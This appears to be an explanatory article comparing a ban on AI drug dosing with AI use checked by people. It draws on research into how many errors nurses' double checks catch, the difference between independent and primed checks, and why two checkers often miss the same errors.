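# When to Forbid a Task to AI and When to Rely on Human Checking: Evidence from Drug Dosing

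## The choice between a ban and a check, and the steps in giving a dose

Most rules for using artificial intelligence (AI) in risky work either forbid the AI to do a task or allow it on the condition that a person checks the result before anyone acts on it. Checking gets more use out of the AI, but it protects people only from the errors the checker catches, and a checker who misses half the errors provides little protection.

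Drug dosing is a good test of how well checking works, because nurses have double-checked each other's doses for decades and researchers have measured how many errors they catch. People now also use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for dosing. In *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*, the patient-safety organisation ECRI ranked their misuse first among its hazards for 2026, noting that clinicians increasingly use them although nobody has validated them for healthcare. ECRI advises verifying a chatbot's answers with a knowledgeable source. Some hospital policies forbid AI to prescribe, while others allow it if a clinician reviews the order.

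### One dose, right and wrong

A child weighs 12 kg and has a fever. A doctor prescribes liquid paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) at 15 mg/kg, meaning 15 milligrams of the drug for each kilogram of body weight. The bottle contains 120 mg in every 5 mL. The sum has two lines:

12 kg × 15 mg/kg = 180 mg

180 mg ÷ 120 mg × 5 mL = 7.5 mL

Two other sources support the answer. The dosing table in *Paracetamol* (2011), an article in the British medicines regulator's bulletin, also gives 7.5 mL of this liquid for children aged two to four. The manufacturer's guidance, Haleon's *Panadol for children*, gives 10–15 mg/kg a dose and at most 60 mg/kg a day. Four doses of 180 mg come to exactly 60 mg/kg for this child, so any upward error would exceed the daily maximum.

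Suppose a misplaced decimal point makes the order read 75 mL. That is 1,800 mg, or 150 mg/kg, which is two and a half times the daily maximum in a single dose. Giving it would take fifteen 5 mL spoonfuls, and most nurses or parents would presumably stop to question the order well before the last one.

Suppose instead that someone weighs the 12 kg child in pounds and enters the result, about 26.5, in a box marked "kg". The calculated dose becomes 26.5 × 15 = 397.5 mg, or about 16.5 mL. The child gets 33 mg/kg a dose and, over four doses, more than twice the daily maximum. On paper, 397.5 mg looks like a normal dose of paracetamol because it is close to the 375 mg that the British table gives for children of eight to ten, who are much older than this child. The arithmetic is also correct, so a colleague who redoes it from the recorded weight will get 16.5 mL as well.

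The tenfold error is far more dangerous if it gets through, but anyone who looks at the volume has a fair chance of catching it. The pounds error is smaller and much harder to see. How well a check works therefore depends a good deal on the kind of error, which in turn depends on the step where it was made.

### Where the errors come in

Once the decision to treat is made, someone has to choose the drug, record the patient's weight, choose the dosing rule, calculate the dose, prepare the medicine and give it. People make dosing errors at every stage. *Medicines dosing errors and how to avoid them* (2026), from Pharmaceutical Press, the publisher of Britain's standard drug reference books, cites an estimate of 237 million medication errors of all kinds a year in England.

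When choosing a drug, a prescriber or pharmacist can pick the wrong line from a list because some drugs have similar names or boxes. The patient then gets the wrong medicine even if every later step is done correctly. A doctor could use a language model at this step by describing the patient and asking what to prescribe.

*Recording the weight.* Bailey, Gaunt and Grissinger (2016), in *Update on Medication Errors Associated with Incorrect Patient Weights*, reviewed 1,291 reports of weight-related errors from Pennsylvania and found that 23.2% involved confusion between pounds and kilograms. Three-quarters of all the errors reached the patient. These are shares of reported errors, so they do not show how often the mistake happens. Bokser (2013), in *A Weighty Mistake*, describes a case very close to the paracetamol example. A nurse in an emergency department entered a toddler's weight of 25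 lb as 25 kg, and the child went home on double the right dose of an antibiotic. No one in the department noticed, though they could see the toddler and 25 kg is nearly twice the weight of a very heavy 17-month-old girl. Her mother, a medical student, spotted the figure in the discharge papers the next evening, after the child had taken four doses.

Hospitals already use language models for a task close to this step, reading patient records. Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, describes an assistant inside the record system of a European university hospital. In five months, 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations with it, mostly to find information or get help with documents. Hughes (2026), in *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool*, reports that the record-software company Epic has released a tool for office visits that also uses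 AI to extract information from patient records. Neither system is a dosing tool, but a model that retrieves a patient's weight from the record will retrieve the wrong weight if that is what the record contains.

*Choosing the rule.* Someone has to choose the rule that gives the 15 mg/kg. Hospitals usually dose children by weight, while the instructions for parents go by age. A rule also specifies how often to give the dose and which weight to use. Someone who mistook the 60 mg/kg daily maximum for a single dose would give our child 720 mg, or 30 mL. In one of the Pennsylvania cases, staff may well have done the arithmetic correctly, but they dosed the antiviral drug aciclovir by the patient's real body weight when they should have used ideal body weight, and the patient went into kidney failure.

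Clinicians now ask AI questions of this kind. Almost two-thirds of American physicians actively use OpenEvidence, an AI medical search tool, according to the company. *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (UW–Madison School of Pharmacy, 2026) reports that Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues at the school found mistakes in OpenEvidence's dosing recommendations for a heart medicine, including a dangerously high dose.

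*Calculating.* For a medicine taken several times a day, Bokser multiplies the daily dose per kilogram by the patient's weight, divides by the number of doses, and rounds to an amount a person can measure. For the paracetamol, 60 mg/kg × 12 kg gives 720 mg a day, or four doses of 180 mg. Each dose is 7.5 mL, which needs no rounding. The arithmetic is simple, but tired people get it wrong. People also ask chatbots to do it. *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* (Hughes, 2026) reports research by Doximity, a clinical AI company, which found many dose errors in general-purpose models. Doximity was launching its own dose-verification tool and found that it did better than those models. The result may be true, but it should be confirmed independently.

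The calculated dose must then be entered correctly in the order. *Weight-based medication errors in children*, a report by England's Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch, describes a case in which it was not. A four-year-old girl weighing 15.2 kg needed 100 units/kg of dalteparin, which stops blood from clotting. The prescriber worked out 1,520 units by hand and correctly rounded this to 1,500. The electronic prescribing system required the prescriber to change the dose manually, but the prescriber did not, and the order went through at 15,000 units. Nobody caught the error during approval, dispensing, checking or administration. The girl received ten times her dose on five occasions over one weekend, and a later scan showed a new bleed in her brain. A tenfold error is not always as easy to spot as 75 mL of syrup. A better calculator could have helped only if its answer had gone into the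 order without anyone retyping it.

*Preparing and giving.* A nurse or parent now has to find the right bottle and draw up the right amount. *Promoting Appropriate Use of Drugs in Children* gives the example of paracetamol drops for infants, which can be five times as concentrated as the syrup. With those drops, the 7.5 mL on the order would hold 900 mg, five times the intended dose. *A Mobile Device App to Reduce Time to Drug Delivery* cites a study of children's resuscitations in which 16% of the syringes were off the prescribed dose by 20%. The nurse or parent then has to give the medicine to the right child, and not too soon after the last dose. A language model might convert milligrams to millilitres for the nurse or answer a question about the bottle, but a person still prepares and gives the dose.

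### Three arrangements

A hospital that has to decide about AI and doses has, roughly, three options.

It can impose a **categorical prohibition**, or **ban**: AI may not do the task at all, whatever checking anyone offers. Under **checked use**, AI does the task and a person must approve the result before it takes effect. Under **tool-augmented use**, the AI gathers the inputs and chooses a formula, and a separate validated program does the calculation. "Validated" here means that someone has tested the program against known answers. For the paracetamol dose, the work divides like this:

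| Step | Ban | Checked use | Tool-augmented use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the weight from the record | Person | AI | AI |
| Choosing 15 mg/kg | Person | AI | AI |
| Working out 7.5 mL | Person or ordinary software | AI | Validated program |
| Approving the dose | Person | Person | Person, if the hospital requires it |
| Preparing and giving | Person | Person | Person |

A ban on AI leaves ordinary software in place. In Bokser's case, the emergency department's ordering system multiplied correctly but used the wrong weight. Tool-augmented use of AI has the same weakness. The program will turn 26.5 kg into 16.5 mL every time, whether or not the weight is right, so there is still a reason to have a person approve the dose.

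### What counts as a check

"A second person checked it" can mean two different things. In an **independent double check**, two people check separately, without telling each other what to expect. In a **primed check**, the second person already knows some or all of the first person's answer. *Independent Double Checks*, from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American body that studies drug errors, gives the example of a nurse who holds up a syringe and a vial and says, "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?" The colleague now expects 5 units and will tend to see 5 units. To check independently, the colleague would read the order, work out the dose and read the syringe before hearing any number.

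Researchers have often failed to distinguish independent checks from primed ones. Only three of the studies in the systematic review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* reported whether and how they did so. When a hospital or a study reports that staff double-check, it is therefore worth asking which kind of check they do.

The distinction matters for AI because the most natural design for checked use is a primed check. The AI puts "7.5 mL" on the screen with a button beside it, and the clinician reads the answer before thinking about the dose. To make the check independent, the hospital would have to hide the AI's figure until the clinician had entered one. That is possible, but the clinician would then do the whole task anyway, and the AI would save much less time.

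Two numbers describe how well any check works. The **detection rate** is the share of the errors present that the check finds, and the **miss rate** is the share it lets through. If people or machines get a fraction *e* of doses wrong and the check has detection rate *d*, then the fraction still wrong afterwards is

*e* × (1 − *d*).

ISMP gives an example with an error rate of 10% and a detection rate of 95%, which leaves undetected errors in 0.5% of doses, or one in 200. That detection rate is at the optimistic end. In *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, a simulation trial from March 2026, nurses checking independently in pairs found 77.7% of the errors, which would leave undetected errors in 2.2% of doses at the same error rate.

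### A ban still leaves the human errors

A ban is not automatically the safe choice, even when nobody has proved that checking works, because the child still needs the paracetamol. Under a ban, a person reads the weight, picks the rule and does the sum, and people make mistakes at all of these steps. None of the real overdoses described above involved a language model, and HSIB cites a finding that 13% of prescriptions written for children contain an error.

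So the comparison is between two leftovers. Write *h* for the share of doses that people get wrong and *a* for the share that AI gets wrong, with detection rates *d*ₕ and *d*ₐ for the checks on each. On a simple count of errors, checked use beats a ban only if

*a* × (1 − *d*ₐ) < *h* × (1 − *d*ₕ).

A more accurate AI can make dosing less safe if reviewers catch fewer of its errors. In an invented example, people get 10% of doses wrong and their colleagues catch 80% of those errors, which leaves 2% of doses wrong. The AI gets only 5% wrong, but reviewers trust it and catch just half of its errors, which leaves 2.5%. Banning the AI is then safer. If reviewers caught 70% of the AI's errors, 1.5% of doses would remain wrong and the ban would be the worse choice. The two options are equally safe when reviewers catch 60% of the AI's errors.

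Evidence that an AI makes some dosing errors, or fewer than doctors do, is therefore not enough to choose between a ban and checked use. The choice also depends on *d*ₐ, the rate at which people catch the AI's errors. Even with that rate, counting errors treats them all as equal, whereas a hospital might sensibly accept several mistaken doses of 8 mL to avoid one of 75 mL.

### Why look at nurses

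Of the quantities related to *d*ₐ, the rate at which nurses catch each other's errors is the best measured. Hospitals around the world have long had nurses check each other's work, so the results do not reflect staff still learning a new practice. The rate can also be measured properly in a simulation, because the researchers plant the errors and know how many there were to find. On an ordinary ward, an error that everyone missed leaves no record, so nobody knows how many there were. The 2026 trial gave nurses 640 chances to catch a planted error.

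The comparison is weak in some places, though, most obviously because nurses are checking other nurses. A nurse knows roughly what mistakes colleagues make and which colleagues are new, and can ask them where a patient's weight came from. A reviewer of AI output has less of this to go on, and may trust the AI either more or less than a colleague. We can't tell which from the nursing figures.

Nurses and reviewers also often look for different things. HSIB distinguishes checking that the prepared medicine matches the prescription from verifying that the prescription is appropriate, and found that hospitals had not made this distinction explicit. Much of the nursing research counts **medication administration errors**, meaning doses given in a way that departs from the order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. Nurses can often find these by comparing the syringe with the order.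 When AI has produced the dose, the order itself is in doubt, and comparing a syringe holding 16.5 mL with an order for 16.5 mL doesn't show whether 16.5 mL is the right dose.

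## How many dosing errors a second check catches

Researchers have tested double-checking in simulations with planted errors and on real wards, where they measure whether fewer errors reach patients when two nurses check. Double-checking does fairly well in the simulations and much less well on the wards.

### Planted errors

In the March 2026 trial, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs through 41 two-hour sessions. They gave some sets of medicines under single-checking and others under independent double-checking, and the researchers randomised both the order of the two conditions and the sets. Since the same nurses worked under both rules, the result can't come from one group being more careful than the other. The nurses found these shares of the planted errors:

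| Nurses | Single check | Independent double check |
|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% |

Overall, a nurse checking alone missed about 34 errors in every 100, and two nurses checking independently, as recommended, missed about 22. The gain may be smaller than this difference, because after statistical adjustment the pairs' detection rate was 11% higher in relative terms, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) of 1% to 21%. The pairs took about five minutes longer over each set of medicines.

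The whole gain came from the experienced nurses. Among the newer ones, detection fell slightly with a second nurse, though a drop that small could easily be chance. The researchers saw signs, especially among the newer nurses, of social loafing, which means putting less effort into a shared task. Oddly, the newer nurses did better alone than the experienced nurses did. The split by experience was a secondary analysis, so it would be sensible to replicate it before basing a policy on it.

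Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, writes that nurses in this trial were 10% less likely to detect planted errors in pairs than alone, which seems to contradict the table. Westbrook, who directs the research centre behind the trial, is apparently comparing each nurse's own performance in the two conditions. A nurse did somewhat worse in a pair, but the two nurses together still found more errors than one nurse working alone.

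Nurses on a ward might well do worse than these figures suggest. The 640 chances to catch an error came in only 1,160 doses, and nurses who keep finding errors will look harder for the next one. The researchers also made sure the double checks were independent. According to Westbrook, nurses overwhelmingly said they could not check independently on a busy ward.

An earlier and smaller simulation in a British children's hospital gave a more favourable result. Its 21 nurses caught 49 of 76 planted problems (64%) when working alone and 37 of 42 (88%) when working in pairs. The problems included prescribing errors and drugs the patient should not have had, so the nurses were doing more than matching a syringe to an order.

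### Some errors are much easier to catch

An average detection rate can hide very large differences between kinds of error. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) tested two kinds separately in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*. They randomly assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses to single-checking or double-checking, and each pair treated a simulated adult patient. The researchers had planted a wrong vial and a wrong dose. The nurses could have caught the wrong dose by calculating the correct one from the patient's weight.

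With a single check, 54% of pairs caught the wrong vial, and with a double check all of them did. Far fewer pairs caught the wrong dose, only 2 of 22 (9%) with a single check and 7 of 21 (33%) with a double check. Averaging the two double-check rates would give about 67%, which greatly understates how often pairs caught the wrong vial and overstates how often they caught the wrong dose.

This is probably because a nurse can spot a wrong vial by reading the label, but someone has to recalculate the dose from the patient's weight to spot a dosing error.

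The trial was small, and the improvement for the wrong dose was not statistically significant. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* points out that the double-checking group gave insulin while the single-checking group gave midazolam, a sedative, and that nurses may take more care over insulin whatever the rule. On the other hand, four of the single-checking pairs double-checked anyway, which would shrink the measured difference between the groups. Pairs who checked independently found both errors more often than pairs who did a primed check. In some pairs, the first nurse was rightly worried about the medicine, but the second nurse talked them out of it.

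How many errors a second checker catches also depends on what the checker has been told to look for. *Double checking the administration of medicines* (Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara, 2012) describes a Canadian simulation in which ten nurses acted as second checkers for chemotherapy pumps. With the old checklist, they caught 3 of 20 cases in which the pump was meant for another patient. They caught 16 of 20 with a new checklist that had a specific line for the patient's identity. The new checklist made no significant difference to how many pump-programming errors they caught.

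The 95% detection rate that ISMP quotes comes from pharmacies, and there is little reason to expect it at a bedside. In one of the two studies behind it, researchers planted errors in medication carts and sample orders, and the checkers found 95% of them however busy they were. Alsulami and colleagues note that pharmacies often separate the check from the original work in time and place, which makes it much easier to keep the check independent. For a second person's check during anaesthesia, ISMP's table lists a detection rate of 58%.

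### What happens on real wards

Westbrook's group had earlier followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a Sydney children's hospital. Over 22 weeks in 2016, trained observers recorded how the nurses prepared, checked and gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. A reviewer who did not know which doses had received a second check then compared these records with the patients' charts to find medication administration errors.

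The hospital required an independent double check for 3,563 of the doses, and its policy explained how to do one, with a flow chart. Nurses did an independent check for 36 of these doses (1.0%), a primed check for 92.5%, and an incomplete check or none for the remaining 6.5%. The study therefore can't show whether independent checks work, but it is good evidence about primed checks. A clinician also does a primed check when an AI's dose is already on the screen.

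The primed checks made no clear difference to the error rate. *Errors in administration of medicine*, Macquarie University's summary of the study, reports 72 errors per 100 doses with double-checking and 71 without. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, nurses and working conditions, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check. The confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher, so a modest benefit is still possible. Only 231 of the 5,140 doses went without a full second check, which limits the precision of the comparison.

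The 72% error rate reflects a broad definition of medication administration error, which excluded only timing errors. Most of the errors were minor, and between 11% and 13% were potentially moderate or serious. The second nurse could not have caught some of them. For example, a nurse can inject an intravenous drug too fast after the colleague who checked the syringe has left. Double-checking could therefore reduce wrong-drug or wrong-dose errors even if it shows no effect on all errors combined.

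For the other 1,577 doses, the nurses could decide whether to double-check. They double-checked 416, and the results look better here. There were 29 errors per 100 doses with a second check and 37 without. The adjusted odds of an error were 29% lower with a second check, a statistically significant difference. Most of the difference came from fewer dose errors.

It's tempting to conclude that double-checking works when nurses choose it. The trouble is that the doses they chose to check were different from the rest. Nurses were more likely to ask for a check when they had under two years' experience, when they weren't doing something else at the same time, and after six in the evening. Even a useless check can look good under these conditions. In an invented example, nurses give 200 doses when they have time and get 25% wrong, and give another 200 in a hurry and get 45% wrong. They ask for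 a second check on 80 of the unhurried doses and 20 of the hurried ones, and the checks catch nothing at all. Then:

Checked: (80 × 25% + 20 × 45%) ÷ 100 = 29%

Unchecked: (120 × 25% + 180 × 45%) ÷ 300 = 37%

These are the same rates as in Sydney. The researchers adjusted for multitasking, experience and other things they had recorded, so the explanation can't be quite this simple. But they could not adjust for how rushed or doubtful a nurse felt. Doubt would bias the comparison the other way. If nurses ask for help with the doses that worry them, the checked doses were harder than average and the checks did more good than the figures show. A colleague may also check more carefully after hearing "I'm not sure about this one" than after hearing the same request twenty times a day. The study can't separate these explanations. But only seven of the 416 checks were independent, so if the benefit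 is real, primed checks produced nearly all of it.

Each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, not counting the time needed to find a second nurse. According to Macquarie University's summary, the checks took 133 nurse-hours a day and cost the hospital A$2.7 million a year. Westbrook's 2026 article cites the same study for about 300 hours a day and A$4.5 million a year, based on more than 3,000 doses a day. The number assumed in the study was about 1,800 doses a day, which fits the lower figures.

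### The older ward studies

Randomised trials on real wards avoid the problem of nurses choosing what to check, but they are very rare. Alsulami and colleagues found just one, from 1992, in an Australian unit for elderly patients. One ward used two nurses for 23 weeks and then one nurse for 23 weeks, a second ward did the reverse, and a third used two nurses throughout. The error rate was 2.98 per 1,000 doses with one nurse and 2.12 with two, a statistically significant difference.

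Double-checking therefore cut errors by 29%, but errors were already rare, so this prevented only 0.86 per 1,000 doses. *Double-checking medication administration* (Ramasamy, Baysari and colleagues, 2013) reports that more than 95% of the errors were minor, and that using one nurse instead of two would have saved 17.1 hours of nursing time per 1,000 doses. That is about 20 hours for each error prevented. If the prevented errors were minor as often as the rest, preventing one that was more than minor took at least 400 hours. The researchers who ran the trial did not recommend double-checking.

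That arithmetic holds only if the trial found most of the errors, and it almost certainly did not. Its rate of two or three errors per 1,000 doses is hundreds of times lower than the Sydney rate. Part of the gap comes from different definitions and medicines, but the 1992 researchers also relied on charts and incident reports, while the Sydney researchers had someone standing next to the nurse. A chart can show that a nurse missed a dose, but usually not that a nurse drew up 16 mL when the order was for 7.5 mL. Errors also fell on all three wards as the trial went on, perhaps because the staff knew about the trial.

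The 2020 review, *Effectiveness of double checking*, found a second randomised trial, on insulin injections, with a worse flaw. The researchers counted errors from nurses' anonymous reports where two nurses checked, but from patients' records where one nurse checked. People report fewer errors than can be found in records, so this method favours double-checking whether or not it works. Even with this bias, the benefit was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the same nurse giving many doses.

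The most favourable ward result comes from a Finnish hospital, where observers watched 1,058 doses and the odds of an error were 56% lower with a double check. The study was otherwise good, but the researchers did not assign the checks at random or define what counted as a double check.

Reports of errors that got past two nurses are weak evidence of how many errors a double check catches. In a Glasgow children's hospital, 130 of 195 reported errors had happened despite a double check. The checks did not necessarily miss two-thirds of all errors, because errors that the checkers caught may never have been reported. Also, if nurses double-check nearly everything, most of the errors that remain will have happened despite a double check.

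### Whether patients come to less harm

None of the studies in the 2020 review measured harm to patients. The review cites estimates that only 1% to 4% of administration errors cause harm, so a check could catch many errors and barely affect patients. A check that catches few errors could still be worth having if those are the deadly ones.

A 24-bed children's intensive care unit in the United States made the best attempt since then, when it stopped requiring double checks for high-risk drugs. Over 40 months the unit gave 37,968 doses of these drugs to 4,417 children. Deaths, length of stay and the number of medication errors staff reported did not change significantly. Westbrook describes this as no increase in errors, which slightly overstates the result because the unit counted only reported errors. Deaths in intensive care also have so many causes that a small number of extra deaths from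 dosing errors would be very hard to detect.

Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Checks Don't Do It Again* (2024) suggests why the second nurse made so little difference there. Computers probably calculated the doses, and nurses scanned a barcode on the medicine, which does much of a second checker's job. The double check was also unusually disruptive. The computer locked until a second nurse signed off, and finding that nurse took an average of 7.5 minutes and up to 32. Other hospitals with the same technology could reasonably drop the check. The result is much weaker evidence about hospitals where nurses still work out doses by hand.

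Manias, Street and colleagues (2021), in *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, analysed 11,540 errors reported at 16 Australian hospitals. Their data include no error-free doses, so they can't show how much harm double-checking prevents. Among the reported errors, the odds of "possible or probable harm" were about 10% lower after adjustment for those that had been through a double check. Before adjustment, the odds were 8% higher, though not significantly. In 90% of the cases that they classed as possible or probable harm, the patient had only needed monitoring to confirm that no harm had occurred.

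In April 2026, Zhao, Liu and colleagues wrote in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* that good evidence that double-checking improves patient outcomes was still lacking.

### Should hospitals keep a few double checks?

Hardly anyone in this literature defends double-checking everything. ISMP does not recommend it for all children or even for all high-alert drugs, those most likely to cause serious harm when someone makes a mistake. It wants hospitals to double-check only a few dangerous steps, make those checks properly independent, and give nurses time to do them. It considers barcode scanning more reliable for confirming the right drug, dose and patient at the bedside. It would reserve the second nurse's check for errors a scanner can't detect, such as a wrongly programmed pump or a drug connected to the wrong line.

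In ISMP's best example, a hospital may have a nurse recalculate a chemotherapy patient's body surface area, which determines the dose, after the prescriber, the computer, a nurse practitioner and several pharmacists have already calculated or checked it. Nobody checks whether this is the right day of the treatment cycle. Having the nurse check the day instead takes no extra work and covers an error that the other checks miss.

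The 2020 review concluded that there was not enough evidence that double-checking reduces errors. ISMP responded in September 2019, after the review appeared online, with *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*. ISMP fairly objected that most of the studies had tested checks on all kinds of medicine, and it does not recommend checking all medicines. It also argued that an average harm rate for all drugs is a poor guide to the harm from the most dangerous ones, which seems right too.

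ISMP's main claim about the evidence has weaker support. Seven of the 13 studies in the review compared errors with and without double-checking, and ISMP says that all seven found fewer errors with it. In one of them, from 12 rural American hospitals, 9 of 10 errors reached the patient when two nurses checked, compared with 16 of 23 when one did. These numbers are small, but they don't show a reduction. Another study, in an Australian hospital, had too few errors to show whether double-checking helped. Alsulami and colleagues report five errors with double-checking and four without, while the 2020 review reports four with and five without.

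Westbrook's group replied in its report on the Sydney study that the evidence did not support ISMP's confidence. By May 2026 Westbrook was calling for an end to mandatory double-checking, so that nurses could decide when they want a second opinion. She was less opposed in 2013, when she co-wrote a briefing with Ramasamy and colleagues in which they wrote that independent checks used selectively had been shown to reduce errors.

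Both sides want fewer checks and differ mainly over who should choose which doses to check. Westbrook can cite the Sydney study, where errors were lower only when nurses chose to check, although that result has the problems described above. Nurses who choose for themselves will also ask about a dose that looks wrong but not about one that looks normal, as a dose based on a weight in pounds can, whereas a rule covers both. In the Sydney study, the least experienced nurses were the most likely to ask for a check, but in the 2026 trial, newer nurses gained nothing from independent checks.

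The checks ISMP recommends may not happen as planned. ISMP cites a survey in which only a quarter of practitioners thought independence was essential, and three-quarters preferred to do the check together. The Sydney hospital had a clear written policy, but only 1% of its checks were independent. Requiring fewer checks might fix this, because nurses would have more time for each one, but no study has properly tested a short list of truly independent checks on a ward. The study in the American intensive care unit came closest, but it could not measure unreported errors.

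The Italian survey *Medical error in neonatal units* is weak evidence against selective checks. Units that double-checked the preparation of high-alert drugs only had six times the odds of reporting five or more errors a year, compared with units that double-checked everything. If too little checking caused this difference, units with no double check should have done even worse, but they did not report significantly more errors than units that checked everything. More likely, the units differed in other ways, such as how many sick babies they treated or how willing they were to report errors, and the survey did not adjust for these.

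Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson (2026), in *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines*, found that double-checking is widespread in hospitals in England, although regulations require it only for intravenous drugs and medicines that need complex calculations. Bradford Teaching Hospitals' *Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)* (2026) describes a feasibility study of removing the checks that hospitals don't need. The study will mainly test whether hospitals can stop doing these checks, and a larger trial would have to test whether stopping is safe.

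## Why a second check misses errors

The usual argument for a second check is a multiplication. If one nurse misses a share *m* of errors, and a colleague who checks independently misses the same share of whatever is left, the two together miss *m* × *m*. The pair's detection rate is then

1 − *m*².

Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Check on Double Checks* (2019) cites an ISMP Canada calculation in which independent double checks cut a 5% error rate to 1 in 400 (5% × 5%).

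In the March 2026 trial, nurses checking alone missed 33.7% of the planted errors. Under this rule, two nurses should have missed about 11% and found about 89%, but they found 77.7%.

| Nurses | Missed by one nurse | Predicted detection by two | Observed detection by two |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 33.7% | 88.6% | 77.7% |
| More experienced | 36.8% | 86.5% | 82.5% |
| Under five years' experience | 27.0% | 92.7% | 67.0% |

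The predictions are rough calculations from the trial's published averages. They assume that every error is equally easy to miss, that a nurse checks as well in a pair as alone, and that a pair catches an error whenever either nurse notices it. The two lower rows also assume that nurses worked with partners of similar experience.

For the experienced nurses, the four-point gap could easily be due to chance. The gap for all nurses together is probably too large to be due to chance. Even if a single check caught only 60.9% of errors, the lowest rate in the trial's confidence interval, two independent checks would catch 84.7%. The confidence interval for the pairs' actual rate goes no higher than 81.9%.

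### Some errors are harder than others

Two nurses can miss the same errors even if neither is careless or influences the other, because some errors are harder to catch. Suppose that half of all errors are easy and half are hard, and that a nurse misses 5% of the easy ones and 62.4% of the hard ones. The average miss rate is still 33.7%. Two nurses checking independently would both miss 0.25% of the easy errors and 38.9% of the hard ones, or 19.6% overall. Together they would catch about 80% of errors, well short of the 89% expected if all errors were equally hard to catch.

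To make a critical system safer, a company can have separate teams write the same program and run the versions side by side, hoping they won't fail together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that even independently written versions tend to fail on the same inputs if some inputs are harder than others.

In terms of dosing, call the chance that a randomly chosen nurse misses a particular error its difficulty, θ. Two independent nurses both miss that error with probability θ². Over all errors, the share that both miss is the average of θ², and this always equals

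(average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the *m*² of the simple rule. The variance measures how much the errors differ in how hard they are to catch. In the example, the first term is 11.4% and the variance is 8.2%, which add up to the 19.6%. Because a variance can't be negative, the simple rule is right only if all errors are equally hard to catch. Otherwise it underestimates how often both checks miss an error.

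Multiplying two failure rates to estimate how often both checks fail assumes that the failures are independent, and the result can be far too optimistic. In an invented example from *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a program fails on 0.58% of inputs and two programs fail together on 0.37%. Squaring 0.58% gives 0.0034%, which is about 110 times too low. The paper also describes a real experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million test cases and found many more simultaneous failures than independence would predict. Groups of three versions that decided by majority vote were still, on average, about ten times as reliable as single versions, though this was a smaller improvement than independence would predict.

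People show the same pattern. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, 22 participants searched for the letter T among Ls and saw each display twice. When a display contained one faint T and one clear one, they missed a T on both viewings 17.8% of the time, compared with 4.8% when both Ts were clear. The same person did both checks in this study, but a colleague would presumably also find a faint T hard to see.

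Dosing errors can differ this much. In the trial by Douglass and colleagues, nurses caught the wrong vial far more often than the wrong dose. But the differences can also be small. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of opioid administration, participants found between 55% and 63% of each of four kinds of error, including expired drugs and documented allergies. Nobody has published data on the difficulty of each planted error in the 2026 trial that would show how much of its shortfall these differences explain.

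Training could help if it made the hard errors easier. A more promising fix is to give the second checker a different method. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the result to software versions that teams deliberately write in different ways. A covariance then replaces the variance, and it is negative if the errors that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. Suppose the second nurse in the example above uses a method that makes the hard errors easy and the easy ones hard. Each nurse still misses 33.7% of errors, but both miss only 5% × 62.4%, or 3.1%, so the pair detects about 97%.

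A second nurse could look up the usual dose by age for the toddler whose weight was recorded in pounds. The table lists 7.5 mL and the order is for 16.5 mL, so the mistake is obvious. Pairing checkers from different professions may also help. In the opioid simulation, nurses and healthcare assistants were better at checking expiry dates, while physicians were more likely to spot the allergies.

Littlewood and colleagues warn that nobody could currently justify assuming a negative covariance in a real system, so a hospital would have to measure how well two checkers using different methods perform together. They also note that one method can be so much worse than the other that two people using the better method would miss fewer errors than a mixed pair.

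### Errors with a shared cause

A **shared-cause error** is one that both checkers miss because they rely on the same wrong source. The weight recorded in pounds is an example if both nurses recalculate the dose from the record. For such an error, θ is 1 or close to it, and adding checkers doesn't help.

Suppose that 10% of errors are of this kind and that a single nurse misses 33.7% of all errors on average. Two nurses checking independently would then detect 83.8% of all errors and three would detect 88.4%, but adding more nurses could never raise detection above 90%. None of the dosing studies described so far measured the true share of errors of this kind, which must vary with how a hospital records weights and where its staff look them up.

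Training nurses to calculate more carefully won't catch a dosing error caused by a wrong weight, because the calculation is correct. Someone has to check the weight against another source, for instance by weighing the child again. In Bokser's case, the mother noticed the wrong weight, presumably because she knew her daughter's real one.

Keeping checkers apart can even make errors with a shared cause harder to find. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 because the separation would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, and that communication is an important defence against mistakes in the requirements. Similarly, a nurse who may not talk to the first checker can't ask where the patient's weight came from. It is probably best for both nurses to reach an answer alone and then discuss it.

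Newer nurses found 73% of errors alone but 67% in pairs. Unequal difficulty and shared causes cannot explain this drop, because even if every newer nurse missed the same 27% of errors, a pair would still find the other 73%. The drop may be chance, but if it is real, the nurses must have checked less well in pairs or failed to act on what they noticed.

### Less effort in a pair

The trial has direct evidence that the newer nurses checked less well when they were the first checker in a pair. Their detection rate was 26% higher when they checked alone. If it was 73% alone, it was about 58% as first checker.

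For nurses of all experience levels, Westbrook puts the drop at 10%, which would lower the average detection rate from 66.3% to about 60%. If second checkers slackened by the same amount, the predicted rate for a pair would fall from 89% to 84%. On this very rough estimate, social loafing accounts for nearly half of the gap between the predicted 89% and the observed 77.7%, and unequal difficulty could plausibly account for the rest. Among the newer nurses, two people who each find 58% of errors should still find 82% between them, so loafing leaves most of their gap unexplained.

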